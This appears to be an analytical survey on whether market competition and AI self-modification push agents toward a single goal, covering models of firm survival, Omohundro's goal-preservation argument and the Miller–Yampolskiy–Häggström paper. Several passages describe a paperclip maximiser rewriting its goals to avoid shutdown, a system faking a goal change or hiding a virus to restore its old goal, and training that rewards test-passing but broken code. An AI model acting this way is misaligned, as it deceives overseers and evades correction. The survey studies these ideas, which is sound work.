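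Some researchers let the rewards themselves change. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, observes that real-world goals emerge from within a system and shift as its surroundings change, and that fixed reward functions can limit an agent's ability to adapt. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that uses an agent's experience during its life to adjust its rewards so that they serve the designers' fixed objective. If an AI system contained both the agent and the process that adjusts its rewards, and kept a drive such as curiosity only while it served the fixed objective, curiosity would be a final end for the agent but only a means for the system as a whole.

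## Does market competition favour firms that pursue profit alone?

A firm that loses money for long enough has to close, while one that makes money can expand. Many economists have therefore concluded that competition leaves mainly firms that act as if profit were their only aim. The people who run firms often have other aims, such as a bigger company or a quiet life. If competition removes those aims, the market is an example of selection reducing several ends to one.

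### Results and motives

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that maximising profit is difficult when the future is uncertain. Each action has many possible outcomes, and the one with the highest average profit may also carry the largest risk of loss. Alchian argued that the market rewards "realized positive profits", however the firm came by them, rather than the attempt to maximise profit.

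Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the stations moved to another road, different travellers would be able to keep moving, even though nobody had changed course.

Even a long record of success may be luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. We can therefore infer little about the merit of a firm's aims from its surviving for a century unless we know how many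 firms started at the same time.

According to Alchian, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, which may require much less than doing the best it could. Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953 that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were rationally maximising their expected returns, because those that don't will tend to lose resources. *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary thinking about business strategy, calls Alchian's version much milder than Friedman's.

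Friedman's claim is about how firms behave. A furniture maker who loves chairs for their own sake would survive in the market Friedman describes if she ran her workshop exactly as a profit-seeker would. So even if Friedman were completely right, firms could still have final ends other than profit, as long as those ends didn't reduce their profits.

The best-known critique is Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Friedman had allowed that a firm's behaviour might result from habit or even chance. Winter objected that selection needs some mechanism to make successful behaviour last. A firm that sets its prices at random may have a lucky year and grow, but it will set next year's prices at random too, and it has no method for other firms to copy. Selection also requires profitable firms to expand, which their owners may not want, and it will be weak where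 competition is weak. According to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Winter also tried to identify when selection could favour maximisers.

### Paying out and staying solvent

A firm can spend its earnings on its owners or keep them as protection against bad years. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, show that this choice can turn Friedman's conclusion upside down. In their model, firms that maximise profit are almost certain to fail eventually, and some firms that don't maximise it have a chance of lasting forever. They assume the following:

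- A firm's earnings fluctuate randomly around an average, and nothing it can do is free of risk.
- It adds its earnings to its capital and may pay some of that capital out. It fails the first time its capital reaches zero.
- Extra capital brings diminishing returns.
- Investors care only about average returns, and they all discount future payments at the same interest rate.

Profit here means the expected value of all payouts, discounted at the interest rate r, until the firm fails at time T:

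E ∫ e^(−rt) dW(t), from 0 to T,

where W(t) is the total paid out by time t. Dutta and Radner reject the obvious alternative of counting earnings, because a manager who maximised earnings would never pay anything out, and investors would get no return.

Each extra pound kept in the firm lowers the risk of failure, but by less than the one before. Above some level of capital, the owners gain more from taking a pound out than from leaving it in. The most profitable policy is therefore to pay out nothing below that level and any capital above it. This stops the firm's capital from growing past that level, where a long enough run of losses could still wipe it out. If the firm keeps facing that risk indefinitely, such a run will almost certainly come.

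A firm that pays out less than it earns on average has no such ceiling. If it earns m a year on average with variance s, pays out a constant w, and starts with capital y, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s],

provided m is greater than w. As its capital grows, the run of losses needed to ruin it gets longer and less likely.

Suppose two firms each start with £4 million and earn £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million. The interest rate is 5 per cent. One firm maximises profit, which here means paying out whatever it holds above about £8.4 million. The other pays out £0.5 million a year.

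| | Maximises profit | Pays out £0.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of expected payouts | £14.9 million | £7.3 million |
| Chance of never failing | 0% | 63% |

The second firm gives up about half of what it could be worth to investors for its chance of lasting. But the first firm can expect to survive for about 110 years. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, the first firm would let its capital build up to about £15.2 million, and its expected life would be about 3,500 years. So the profit maximiser's weakness comes from impatience and could take a very long time to show. A single-goal agent that cared almost as much about the distant future as the present would keep a much larger reserve.

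The profit maximiser also tries to survive when it is near bankruptcy. If it can choose among several ways of doing business, it picks the one there with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, just as a firm that cared only about survival would. Near its ceiling, it picks the one with the highest average earnings, however risky.

### Who gets funded

Friedman's argument could still hold if firms that pay out too little never find investors. Dutta and Radner reply that investors demand only the market rate of return. A firm with unusually good technology can pay that rate and use the surplus to build up reserves. Only the least productive firms that get funding have to maximise profit to get it. This reasoning requires either that firms differ in potential productivity or that starting a firm involves no sunk costs.

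Profit maximisers are eventually outnumbered even when new ones keep entering the market. Suppose ten profit maximisers like the first firm in the table start each year, along with an average of one firm that will never fail. Since the profit maximisers last 110 years on average, their number levels off at about 1,100. The number of firms that never fail keeps rising by about one a year, so they eventually make up almost the whole population. But they take about 1,100 years just to match the profit maximisers in number, and no real market stays the same for nearly that long.

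Dutta and Radner identify one case in which Friedman's argument holds. If anyone could instantly make unlimited copies of the most productive firm, investors would accept only copies whose managers maximised profit. If copying takes any time at all, their own result holds instead. Software comes closer to this exception than factories do, although copies of a program still need hardware and customers.

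Shareholders or competitors might also take over a firm that hoarded too much, but Dutta and Radner leave out takeovers. They do consider letting a failing firm raise more money. Repeated rescues could then keep a profit maximiser in business, but if each rescue costs more than the last, its owners will eventually prefer to sell off what is left.

The answer also depends on whether we measure success by the number of firms or by their wealth. Dutta and Radner cite a model of competition between products, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that put survival first come to dominate the population, but the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. If influence depends on resources, those few firms could still have the most influence.

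A surviving firm doesn't need several ends either. A firm that wanted only to survive would still pay its investors, because it needs their money to get started. Dutta and Radner deliberately don't specify what their surviving firms want. Their result counts against one particular goal, maximising the present value of payouts, and favours whatever makes a firm keep larger reserves than that goal would justify.

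### Harming a rival more than oneself

The firms in Dutta and Radner's main model compete for capital, but none can reduce another's sales. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms with market power, whose decisions change their competitors' profits. Such a firm may act in a way that lowers its own profit but lowers its competitors' profits more. This reduces its chance of survival but leaves it more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer calls this behaviour "spiteful" and concludes that Friedman's claim is not true in general.

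Suppose two firms make the same product, and the margin on each unit (its price minus the cost of making it) is 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of units they produce. The price falls as their total output rises. A firm that wants only profit does best to make (12 − q)/2 units when its rival makes q. If both want only profit, each makes 4 units, the margin is 4, and each earns 16.

If firm 1 makes 6 units while its rival still makes 4, the margin drops to 2. Firm 1's profit falls by a quarter, to 12, and its rival's falls by half, to 8. If the market eliminates whichever of the two earns less, firm 1 survives. A firm that makes 6 units never earns less than its rival in this market, because it earns (6 − q)² more than a rival that makes q. But if both firms learn this and make 6, the margin is zero and neither earns anything.

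The spiteful firm loses its advantage if we add a second market with two more profit-seekers, each earning 16. The three profit-seekers then average about 13.3, more than the spiteful firm's 12. Spite gives a firm an advantage only when selection compares it mainly with the firms it has harmed, as in an industry with a handful of large competitors.

Firm 1 in this example might have two aims, making money and hurting its rival, or it might equally have the single aim of staying ahead. The example gives a firm a reason to aim for something other than profit alone, but it doesn't show that a mixture of aims does better than some other single aim.

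### A manager who is paid for sales

In a model of delegation that the economist John Vickers published in 1985, an owner who wants only profit may make more by hiring a manager who wants sales as well as profit. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed a similar model two years later. In both models, there are few firms, owners choose how to reward their managers before the managers decide how much to produce, and each manager can see how rival firms reward theirs.

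Firm 1's owner could tell the manager to maximise profit plus a bonus of 3 for each unit sold. The manager then chooses q₁ to maximise

q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + 3q₁.

For any given output by the rival, this makes him produce 1.5 units more than a pure profit-seeker would. The rival sees this coming and cuts back, because flooding the market would ruin the price for both of them. Firm 1 then expands a little further, and they settle at 6 units for firm 1 and 3 for the rival. The margin is 3, so firm 1 earns 18. (These figures leave out the manager's pay, which the owner can set separately so that the bonus affects only his choices.)

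| | Firm 1 makes | Rival makes | Firm 1 earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 has a visible bonus of 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both have a visible bonus of 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| Firm 1 has a hidden bonus of 3 | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 | 10 |

The rival's owner can do the same. If one firm's bonus is c, the other's best bonus is 3 − c/4, so each bonus is the best response to the other when both are 2.4. Each firm then earns 11.52, much less than if both managers had wanted only profit. But a firm that dropped its bonus while its rival kept one would earn even less, 10.24.

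The manager's liking for sales raises Firm 1's profit only by leading the rival to cut back, and a rival that can't see the bonus has no reason to do so. Firm 1's manager, expecting the rival to make 4 units, makes 5.5, and the firm earns 13.75, where a pure profit-seeker would have earned 16. If he made 6 units anyway, as he would with a visible bonus, the firm would earn only 12.

When managers' aims are visible, a manager who wants profit and some sales beats both one who wants only profit and one who wants only sales. The manager who wants only sales would keep producing long after the firm had started to lose money on every unit. This is a clearer case for mixed aims than anything in Dutta and Radner's model.

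However, the advantage comes from commitment, and an agent can commit itself without having several ends. A single-minded owner could sign a contract to deliver 6 units, with a heavy penalty for falling short, and would make the same profit of 18. A manager who wanted only profit but wrongly believed that each unit cost 3 less to make would produce as much as the manager with the bonus. Even in the delegation example, the owner still has one goal. Only the manager values sales as an end, and the owner uses that to increase profit.

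The bonus must also be hard to undo. Once the rival has settled on 3 units, firm 1's owner would like to cancel the bonus secretly, because the firm would then make 4.5 units and earn 20.25. A rival that suspected this would ignore the announcement and go back to making more. An AI system that could show others its code and prove that it couldn't change the code might meet this condition more easily than a company with private contracts.

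Which extra aim helps depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms with somewhat different products compete by setting prices, owners want managers to care less about sales than a profit-seeker would. Such a manager charges more, which leads the rival firm to raise its price too. The model therefore does not support the general claim that firms benefit from valuing sales for their own sake, since in some markets they benefit from managers who are averse to sales.

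### Aims that others can and cannot see

No owner has to plan any of this. Suppose firms, or animals, differ in what they want, and those that earn more multiply. Bisin and Iantchev describe indirect evolutionary theory, a field that studies which preferences would survive this process.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel gave the most general result of this kind in 2007. They showed that in almost every game, and for almost every way a player's aims can differ from its real payoffs, some degree of difference raises those payoffs because of how opponents respond. So if higher earners spread at the expense of lower earners in these games, the population will not settle into one made up only of pure payoff-maximisers.

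The two firms show why this is so general. If firm 1 has a hidden bonus of b, and its rival makes 4 units, firm 1 earns

16 − b²/4.

If the bonus is visible, it earns

16 + 4b/3 − 2b²/9.

A hidden bonus of 0.3 lowers the firm's profit by only about 0.02, because a profit-seeker is already at the peak of its profit curve, where the curve is nearly flat. A visible bonus of the same size raises profit by 0.38, because the rival responds in proportion to the bonus. A small distortion therefore has almost no direct effect on profit, and its effect through other firms' responses is much larger. If a distortion in one direction makes opponents respond in a way that harms the firm, a distortion in the other direction will usually help it.

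In a large population that meets in pairs, visibility can decide which type takes over. Each entry in this table gives the earnings of a rare newcomer, followed by those of the established type:

| | Aims visible | Aims hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with a bonus of 3 among pure profit-seekers | 18 against 16 | 13.75 against 16 |
| Pure profit-seeker among firms with a bonus of 3 | 9 against 10 | 12.25 against 10 |

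When firms can see each other's aims, those with the bonus spread from a small initial share, and firms that seek only profit cannot displace them, even though everyone ends up poorer. When aims are hidden, firms that seek only profit spread and hold their position once they are common.

In 2001, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo reached a similar conclusion about hidden aims. They compared individuals who care only about their own payoffs with individuals who also care about how they do relative to others. If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, individuals who care only about their own payoffs are stable in essentially any standard setting, provided the population divides into many separate groups. This division removes the advantage of Schaffer's spiteful firms. The firm with a hidden bonus earns 13.75 and its direct rival earns 10, so it would win in a population of two. But if the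 population includes one other market of profit-seekers, the profit-seekers across both markets average 14.

The result for the visible case could change if the table allowed more than one kind of newcomer. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) let any preferences arise and found that, when players can see each other's preferences, an outcome is stable only if it is efficient, meaning that the players couldn't earn more on average by acting differently. Two firms that each earn 11.52 are not at an efficient outcome, since they would each earn 18 if both made 3 units. A few newcomers could treat the established firms as those firms treat each other, but make only 3 units when they met another newcomer. They would do no worse against the established firms and much better against each other. So visibility can favour aggression that lowers profits if a taste for sales is the only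 possible departure from pursuing profit alone, but it can favour cooperation if agents can have more flexible aims.

Dekel and colleagues found that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the real payoffs. In the example, this means each firm makes 4 units. Like Friedman's claim, the result limits what the firms do without determining what they want.

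Most real cases lie between full visibility and none, since competitors can learn something about a firm's aims from its history and from how it pays its managers. Suppose the rival may discover firm 1's bonus but otherwise makes 4 units, and firm 1 knows which has happened. A bonus of 3 raises firm 1's average earnings only if the probability of discovery is above about 53 per cent. A bonus of 0.3 raises them even if the probability is 10 per cent, but only from 16 to about 16.02. Dekel and colleagues likewise found that an inefficient equilibrium, such as the one where both firms make 4, may become unstable if there is even a slight chance that players can see each other's preferences. But a bonus that adds only 0.02 to earnings would spread very slowly, and chance could easily eliminate it in a market with few firms.

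## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep a single goal?

An AI system that could edit its own code might choose its own goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that any agent can in principle modify itself if it is part of the world it acts on and has versatile enough means of acting. Such an agent is usually expected to improve its abilities but leave its final goals unchanged.

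### The case for leaving a goal alone

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would work out what their goals were and represent them as utility functions. In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained why they would then protect those functions. His example is an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had cared about. While the agent still loves books, it can foresee this and has good reason to prevent it. It can judge a change of goal only by the goal it has now, and by that standard its present goal will nearly always be best.

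Everitt and colleagues mention the worry that highly intelligent systems may switch to goals that are easier to achieve. An agent would do this if it judged each possible future by the goal it would have in that future. An agent that judges futures by its present goal gains nothing from switching to an easier one. Omohundro describes a chess program that counts its wins in a register. If its goal is to maximise the number in the register, it will stop playing and raise the number directly, but changing the number doesn't help if its goal is to win games.

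Bostrom considers keeping the same goals to be, in a sense, more basic than survival for software. A program can move to another machine, copy itself exactly, and perhaps exchange its memories and skills for new ones, so its survival may consist largely of keeping the same goals. People seem more willing to let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests this may often be because they don't know precisely what their values are.

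Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere physical:

- The function may refer to itself. An agent might want the function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, and the best way to achieve this is to replace the function. Omohundro calls this case very obscure.
- The function may take up a lot of storage. The agent could then gain by deleting any part that it never expects to use.
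- Other agents may respond to what the function contains. An agent that adds a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and reveals it to others may deter them from attacking. Omohundro credits this exception to Carl Shulman.

Changing goals to save storage can only reduce the number of ends. For example, an agent that values both paperclips and the welfare of unicorns could drop the second end once it is certain that there are no unicorns. Changing goals for deterrence adds an end, because the agent now values revenge for its own sake. Bostrom lists similar exceptions, but also includes cases where others simply care what an agent's goals are. The agent might then change its goals to please or frustrate them.

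### Adding an end to be believed

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the last of Omohundro's exceptions into a general argument. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The paper begins with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to turn it off. The maximiser considers promising to look after their welfare, but it realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole, because people it didn't yet care about would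 also have reason to fear it. As a result, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

Three conditions are likely to cover most cases in which a system would want to make such a change:

1. It expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it changes the function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

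Their basic example is a game in which Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the system wants to promise her a reward for playing Nice. Suppose, for illustration, that Nice brings the system 10 extra paperclips and the reward uses up 3. Once Alice has played Nice, a pure paperclip maximiser does better by withholding the reward, because it then has 10 extra paperclips instead of 7. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, so the system gets nothing. Now suppose the system visibly gives itself a penalty, worth 4 paperclips, for breaking its promise. Breaking the promise is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the system and keeping it is worth 7, so Alice can rely on the reward and plays Nice. The system ends up with 7 extra paperclips instead of none, which is better by its original standard.

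The system would get the same 7 paperclips if it kept the promise without changing what it wants, but Alice moves first, and she acts on what she expects the system to want later. Whether this is a real obstacle depends on how a rational agent makes decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose as if its choice settled what anyone who can predict its reasoning will expect. A paperclip maximiser that followed this theory, and whose reasoning Alice could predict, would pay the reward for the sake of paperclips alone. If advanced systems reason this way, much of the pressure to add new ends disappears. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters for some of their cases, but they leave it aside.

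A system that expects to make many deals may also earn trust through reputation, keeping its word now so that others will believe it later. Miller and colleagues reply that the gain from a single betrayal may be too large for this to work. The ability to rewrite itself also gives a system less reason to protect its reputation, because after cheating it could win back trust by editing its utility function. Once others know that a system could make itself honest, they may treat its failure to do so as a sign that it means to deceive them.

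Honesty can also be a handicap. In another of their examples, a system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell. A system that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one. If the system loses 10 in a raid and 100 when the castle is destroyed, an honest system loses 50 on average. A system that everybody knows can lie always loses 10, because attackers can't rely on what it says and so raid the fields. The system would therefore do better to value honesty only in some dealings.

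Other added goals are hostile. Two agents might have to divide $100 and get nothing unless they agree. An agent that has made itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would both get nothing. An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. Blackmail is hard to define, though, because a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment is also refusing to give something unless they get something in return. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might openly make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies make them to hurt it. Those paperclips would still count towards its original goal.

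All this depends on other agents being able to see the change, as with the manager's bonus in the economic models. A system might show its code, or several systems might submit to a program that reports only their utility functions. But a system would do better if it could convince others that it had changed without really changing. It might also change sincerely after hiding a virus that would later restore its old goal. The new version would not want the old goal back, so it would have to spend resources searching for such a virus, and its partners would still have reason to worry. These costs reduce what the system gains from the change.

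The system could also commit itself without acquiring a new end, as the firm's owner does by signing a contract with a penalty. It could deposit 4 paperclips with a third party, who would destroy them if it broke its promise. Rewriting its utility function is the better choice only where deposits, contracts and automatic penalties use too many resources or don't cover enough situations.

### How much of the original goal survives?

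How far a system goes depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues distinguish three environments:

| Environment | Expected effect on the original goal |
|---|---|
| One system is far more powerful than any other agent | It keeps the goal |
| A few other agents are strong enough to matter | It adds some other ends |
| Many equals compete, and falling slightly behind is fatal | It gives up almost all of the goal |

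A system that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would probably keep its goal unchanged. But one that dominated only the solar system might expect to meet its equals elsewhere. It might then care how its treatment of life on Earth would look to them.

Miller and colleagues challenge the orthogonality thesis by arguing that a more intelligent system would understand game theory better, so its utility function would come to depend on its intelligence. They distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in any given environment. In the weak version, more or less any such pair is compatible in some environment. Their examples count only against the strong version, and the published paper's title, as Häggström (2020) gives it, refers to the "strong orthogonality thesis".

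The model of extreme competition assumes that many systems compete for limited resources they need to survive, and that any system slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. It also assumes that all the systems have the same technology and don't coordinate to limit the competition. Each day, every system meets another at random, and the two can reliably cooperate only by showing in their utility functions that they intend to. Each system gives a share p of the weight in its utility function to ends that help it influence other agents in this way, and 1 − p to everything else it wants. The higher p is, the more resources the system gets.

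A small version of the model shows why p keeps rising. Ten systems all start with p = 0.5, and each day the one with the lowest p starves, with ties broken at random. A system that moves to 0.51 is safe and gives up almost none of the weight on its original goal. The others then have to match it or go higher, and the same reasoning applies at 0.6 and at 0.9. Even a paperclip maximiser accepts each step, because it will make more paperclips if it survives with 1 per cent of its weight on paperclips than if it starves with half. Miller and colleagues compare this to perfect competition, in which firms compete away all their profits.

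So a system that took on extra ends to bargain may keep almost nothing of its original end. This result depends on the assumption that more weight always brings more resources. That assumption fails in the game with Alice, because any penalty above 3 paperclips makes the promise believable and a penalty of 50 earns the system nothing more. If most deals are like this one, p stops rising once the system is trustworthy enough. It keeps rising if partners always choose the most committed ally available, or if nobody knows how large the next temptation will be.

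It is also doubtful that a system with p close to one would have a single final end. Miller and colleagues suggest that competing systems might converge on nearly the same utility function, "one optimized for survival". But a utility function can help an agent survive without valuing survival. An agent that wanted only to survive would break its word whenever that was safe, which would make it a poor ally. In Miller and colleagues' examples, agents gain influence by caring about keeping promises, punishing attackers and refusing blackmail, each for its own sake. Competition might therefore replace the goal of making paperclips with several new ends that are useful for dealing with other agents.

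### What could limit the change

The systems could agree to cap p well below one, and each would then keep much of what it originally wanted. But any of them could gain by secretly exceeding the cap. Cheating is harder here than in many such agreements, because a higher p helps only if somebody can see it. A system could still cheat by revealing its higher p only to the one neighbour it wanted to impress.

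To protect its original goal, a system could also add a clause each time it rewrote its utility function, making it refuse any later change that would make things worse by its original standard. Miller and colleagues therefore expect the weight on paperclips to shrink but probably never to reach zero. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that even the smallest disadvantage is fatal. Under that assumption, a system with 1 per cent of its weight on paperclips will lose to one with none. Some weight on paperclips can survive only if competition is slightly less fierce than they assume.

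They explain the need for a clause with a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To trust each other, both adopt a utility function with half its weight on each product. They then meet a third, powerful system that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. With invented quantities, the choices might look like this:

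| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score with half weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alliance | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| War with the third system | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adopting the third system's tastes | 0 | 150 | 75 |

The paperclip maximiser is right to join the alliance, because joining raises output of paperclips from 40 to 60. When the third system arrives, the former paperclip maximiser compares 75 with 20 and gives in. Each change seems good by the standard it holds at the time, yet it ends up hating paperclips in a world that contains none. Goal preservation stopped it from making any single change that it would have rejected beforehand, but did not stop a series of changes from leading to this outcome.

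With the clause, the paperclip maximiser would also have compared 20 paperclips with none, and refused to give in. But the former thumbtack maximiser has no reason to refuse, since giving in produces 150 thumbtacks and war only 20. The clause might therefore leave the paperclip maximiser to fight both of the others. Clauses can also make partners suspicious, because a thumbtack maximiser won't put much trust in an ally that could easily stop valuing thumbtacks at its next edit.

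Competition may not favour one utility function over all others either. The best function near a black hole might differ from the best one in the empty space between galaxies. The best function might also depend on which functions other agents have. For example, Miller and colleagues imagine aggressive and passive systems. An aggressive system gets its way against a passive one, but two aggressive systems waste resources fighting.

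Suppose the prize in each meeting is worth 2 and losing a fight costs 4. Two passive systems share the prize and get 1 each. An aggressive system takes the whole 2 from a passive one, which gets nothing. Two aggressive systems fight, and each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, for an average of −1. If a share x of the population is aggressive, the average results are:

- aggressive: −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x
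- passive: 1 − x

The two averages are equal when x is one half. If 60 per cent of systems are aggressive, they average 0.2 and passive ones 0.4, so the passive type spreads. If 40 per cent are aggressive, they average 0.8 and passive ones 0.6, so the aggressive type spreads. The population therefore settles at half of each. Both types persist without any agent having more than one end. The average results would be the same if every system were aggressive half the time, at random.

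### Conflict inside one agent

An agent whose ends conflict may have a reason to change them even without rivals. Omohundro points out that a system that likes both chess and draughts has to decide how to weigh one against the other. If it has no consistent way to do this, its preferences may be circular. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling and never be better off. Markets and natural selection tend to remove such an inconsistency, but only where a competitor is currently exploiting it. A self-improving system can look for all its possible weaknesses and repair them in advance. Omohundro argues that the limit of this process is an agent that maximises the expected value of one utility function.

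In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist questioned whether an advanced AI system would be a collection of skills controlled by one fixed goal. People don't seem to work like that. Their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change, yet humans gained their abilities faster than any other ape. Nostalgebraist accepted that an agent that already has a fixed goal will protect it, but objected that this doesn't explain why an agent would develop one. A system without a fixed goal might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are, and so might be much less dangerous.

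Rob Bensinger replied that an agent with unstable goals has reasons to make them stable. He imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants quite different things. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Each would prefer almost any stable arrangement that gave her some of what she wanted, so they might agree to become a single agent that pursues a fixed compromise. Neither needs a stable goal beforehand to see that stability would help, even if each would rather make her own goal permanent.

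Bensinger also described a less friendly possibility, in which human Alice chains up the werewolf, cures herself, or brainwashes her other self. She is in charge for most of the month, so she has plenty of time to prepare. Merging is attractive only when neither side can easily defeat the other. If one end governs an agent's behaviour when it first becomes able to rewrite itself, the agent may remove its other ends.

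Quintin Pope argued that a learning system has something closer to a continuous spread of possible values than a set of separate values with fixed contents. Different values become active in different situations, and the spread changes as the system meets new situations. He also argued that an agent's existing values can give it a reason to adopt a new one. His example is a person with everyday rules such as "don't steal" and "be nice", which don't help her much in choosing between charities. She considers adopting classical utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much happiness as possible. This would help her choose a charity, but it might also require her to break the everyday rules. Pope describes what follows as a negotiation, in which she looks for cases where the new value conflicts with the old ones. Each time she finds one, she can revise the new value, restrict it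 to certain situations, or reject it.

On this account, an agent that reflects can gain new final ends without outside competition, and its old ends survive because they limit the new ones. Pope and Bensinger disagree less than they first appear to. Pope accepted that if the parts of a mind were intelligent enough, they should agree on a joint policy that made the whole act as though it had a utility function. He expected an agent to reach such a policy through what he called value reflection, a search for better trade-offs among the values it already holds. He also thought that AI systems would probably, by default, manage their values much as people do. Neither offered experimental evidence.

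Another reply compared a mind to a market. An AI system might split its thinking among many separate modules, either because hardware limits force it to or because modules work better. The modules could then trade computing time with each other, and the system as a whole need not face any pressure towards one coherent utility function.

A mind like this could follow the rule of accepting a change only when it serves at least one end and harms none. No series of such changes can bring it back to where it began, so Omohundro's traveller is no argument against it. But the rule makes it miss opportunities. Suppose it is offered 100 changes, each of which adds 10 to one of its two ends and takes 1 from the other, and each end is equally likely to benefit. It would reject every change because each harms one end, but if it accepted them all, each end would gain about 450.

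Both ends would therefore do better if the agent adopted a fixed policy, in advance, of accepting such offers. That policy implies a rough rate of exchange between the ends, which is a large step towards Bensinger's compromise. But if 95 of the 100 offers favoured the first end, the second would lose 45 overall, and a module devoted to it would refuse to merge unless it received something in return. The policy also has to be binding, because on every offer one of the modules would prefer to back out. An agent that can rewrite itself may be able to make the policy binding, while people can usually manage only resolutions and habits.

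Others in the discussion were cautious about this argument. One noted that no theorem shows that only agents with a utility function are reflectively stable. An agent that looks for a good enough outcome rather than the best one may have no reason to change itself. Another thought it coherent to expect that the first transformative AI systems will lack a single final goal and that sufficiently advanced ones will have one.

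### Is a merged compromise still a mixture?

If human Alice and werewolf Alice merge into an agent that values what each of them wanted, the new agent has several final ends. It has one utility function, but neither set of wants is a means to the other. The merged agent has a reason to preserve its goals, including both sets of wants, so a mixture of ends can be reflectively stable.

However, a compromise based on a weighted sum can lead an agent to put all its resources into one end. For example, if the allied paperclip and thumbtack maximisers both give half weight to each product, and paperclips take slightly fewer resources to make, both will make only paperclips. A thumbtack maximiser that foresaw this would refuse those terms and insist on a guaranteed share of the resources, or on a formula with diminishing returns such as √A + √B. Careful bargaining is therefore more likely to produce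 a lasting mixture of ends than simply averaging the parties' utility functions.

Careful bargaining can also leave an agent with a single goal. Suppose an agent has two sides that each want to make a different product. It could make 100 of either product with all its resources, but only 40 of each if it divided them, because it would need two sets of machinery. If each side cares only about the average amount of its own product, both should prefer to toss a coin and let the winner's goal take over, since each would then get 50 on average instead of 40. If dividing the resources would produce 60 of each, both should prefer to divide them.

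## Does training give AI models one goal or several?

Most of today's general-purpose AI models are large language models, networks that produce text one small piece at a time. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then show it examples of good answers and reward the outputs they want, often through reinforcement learning. If the finished model has motives, they come from what it learned from the text and from the internal computations that reward strengthened.

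### What reward strengthens

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for networks, the training program makes rewarded actions more likely by adjusting the model's parameters along the slope of the average reward J:

∇J = E[Σ R ∇log π(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, R is the total reward for a run, and the sum covers the steps of the run. No term in the formula represents why the model acted as it did, so two models with different goals receive the same reward if they act alike in every training situation.

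In an invented example, a model decides whether to submit a change to a program. One internal computation favours changes that make the program work, with strength a, and another favours changes that pass the tests, with strength b. When a change does both, the model submits it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)). Suppose every change in training does both, and submitting one earns a reward of 1. The slope of the average reward with respect to each strength is p(1 − p), so training raises both by the same amount. Learning almost stops once a + b reaches about 4.

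| Strengths before training (a, b) | Strengths after training | Submits a change that works and passes | Submits a change that passes but breaks the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 3, 0 | 3.5, 0.5 | 98% | 5% |
| 0, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 | 98% | 95% |

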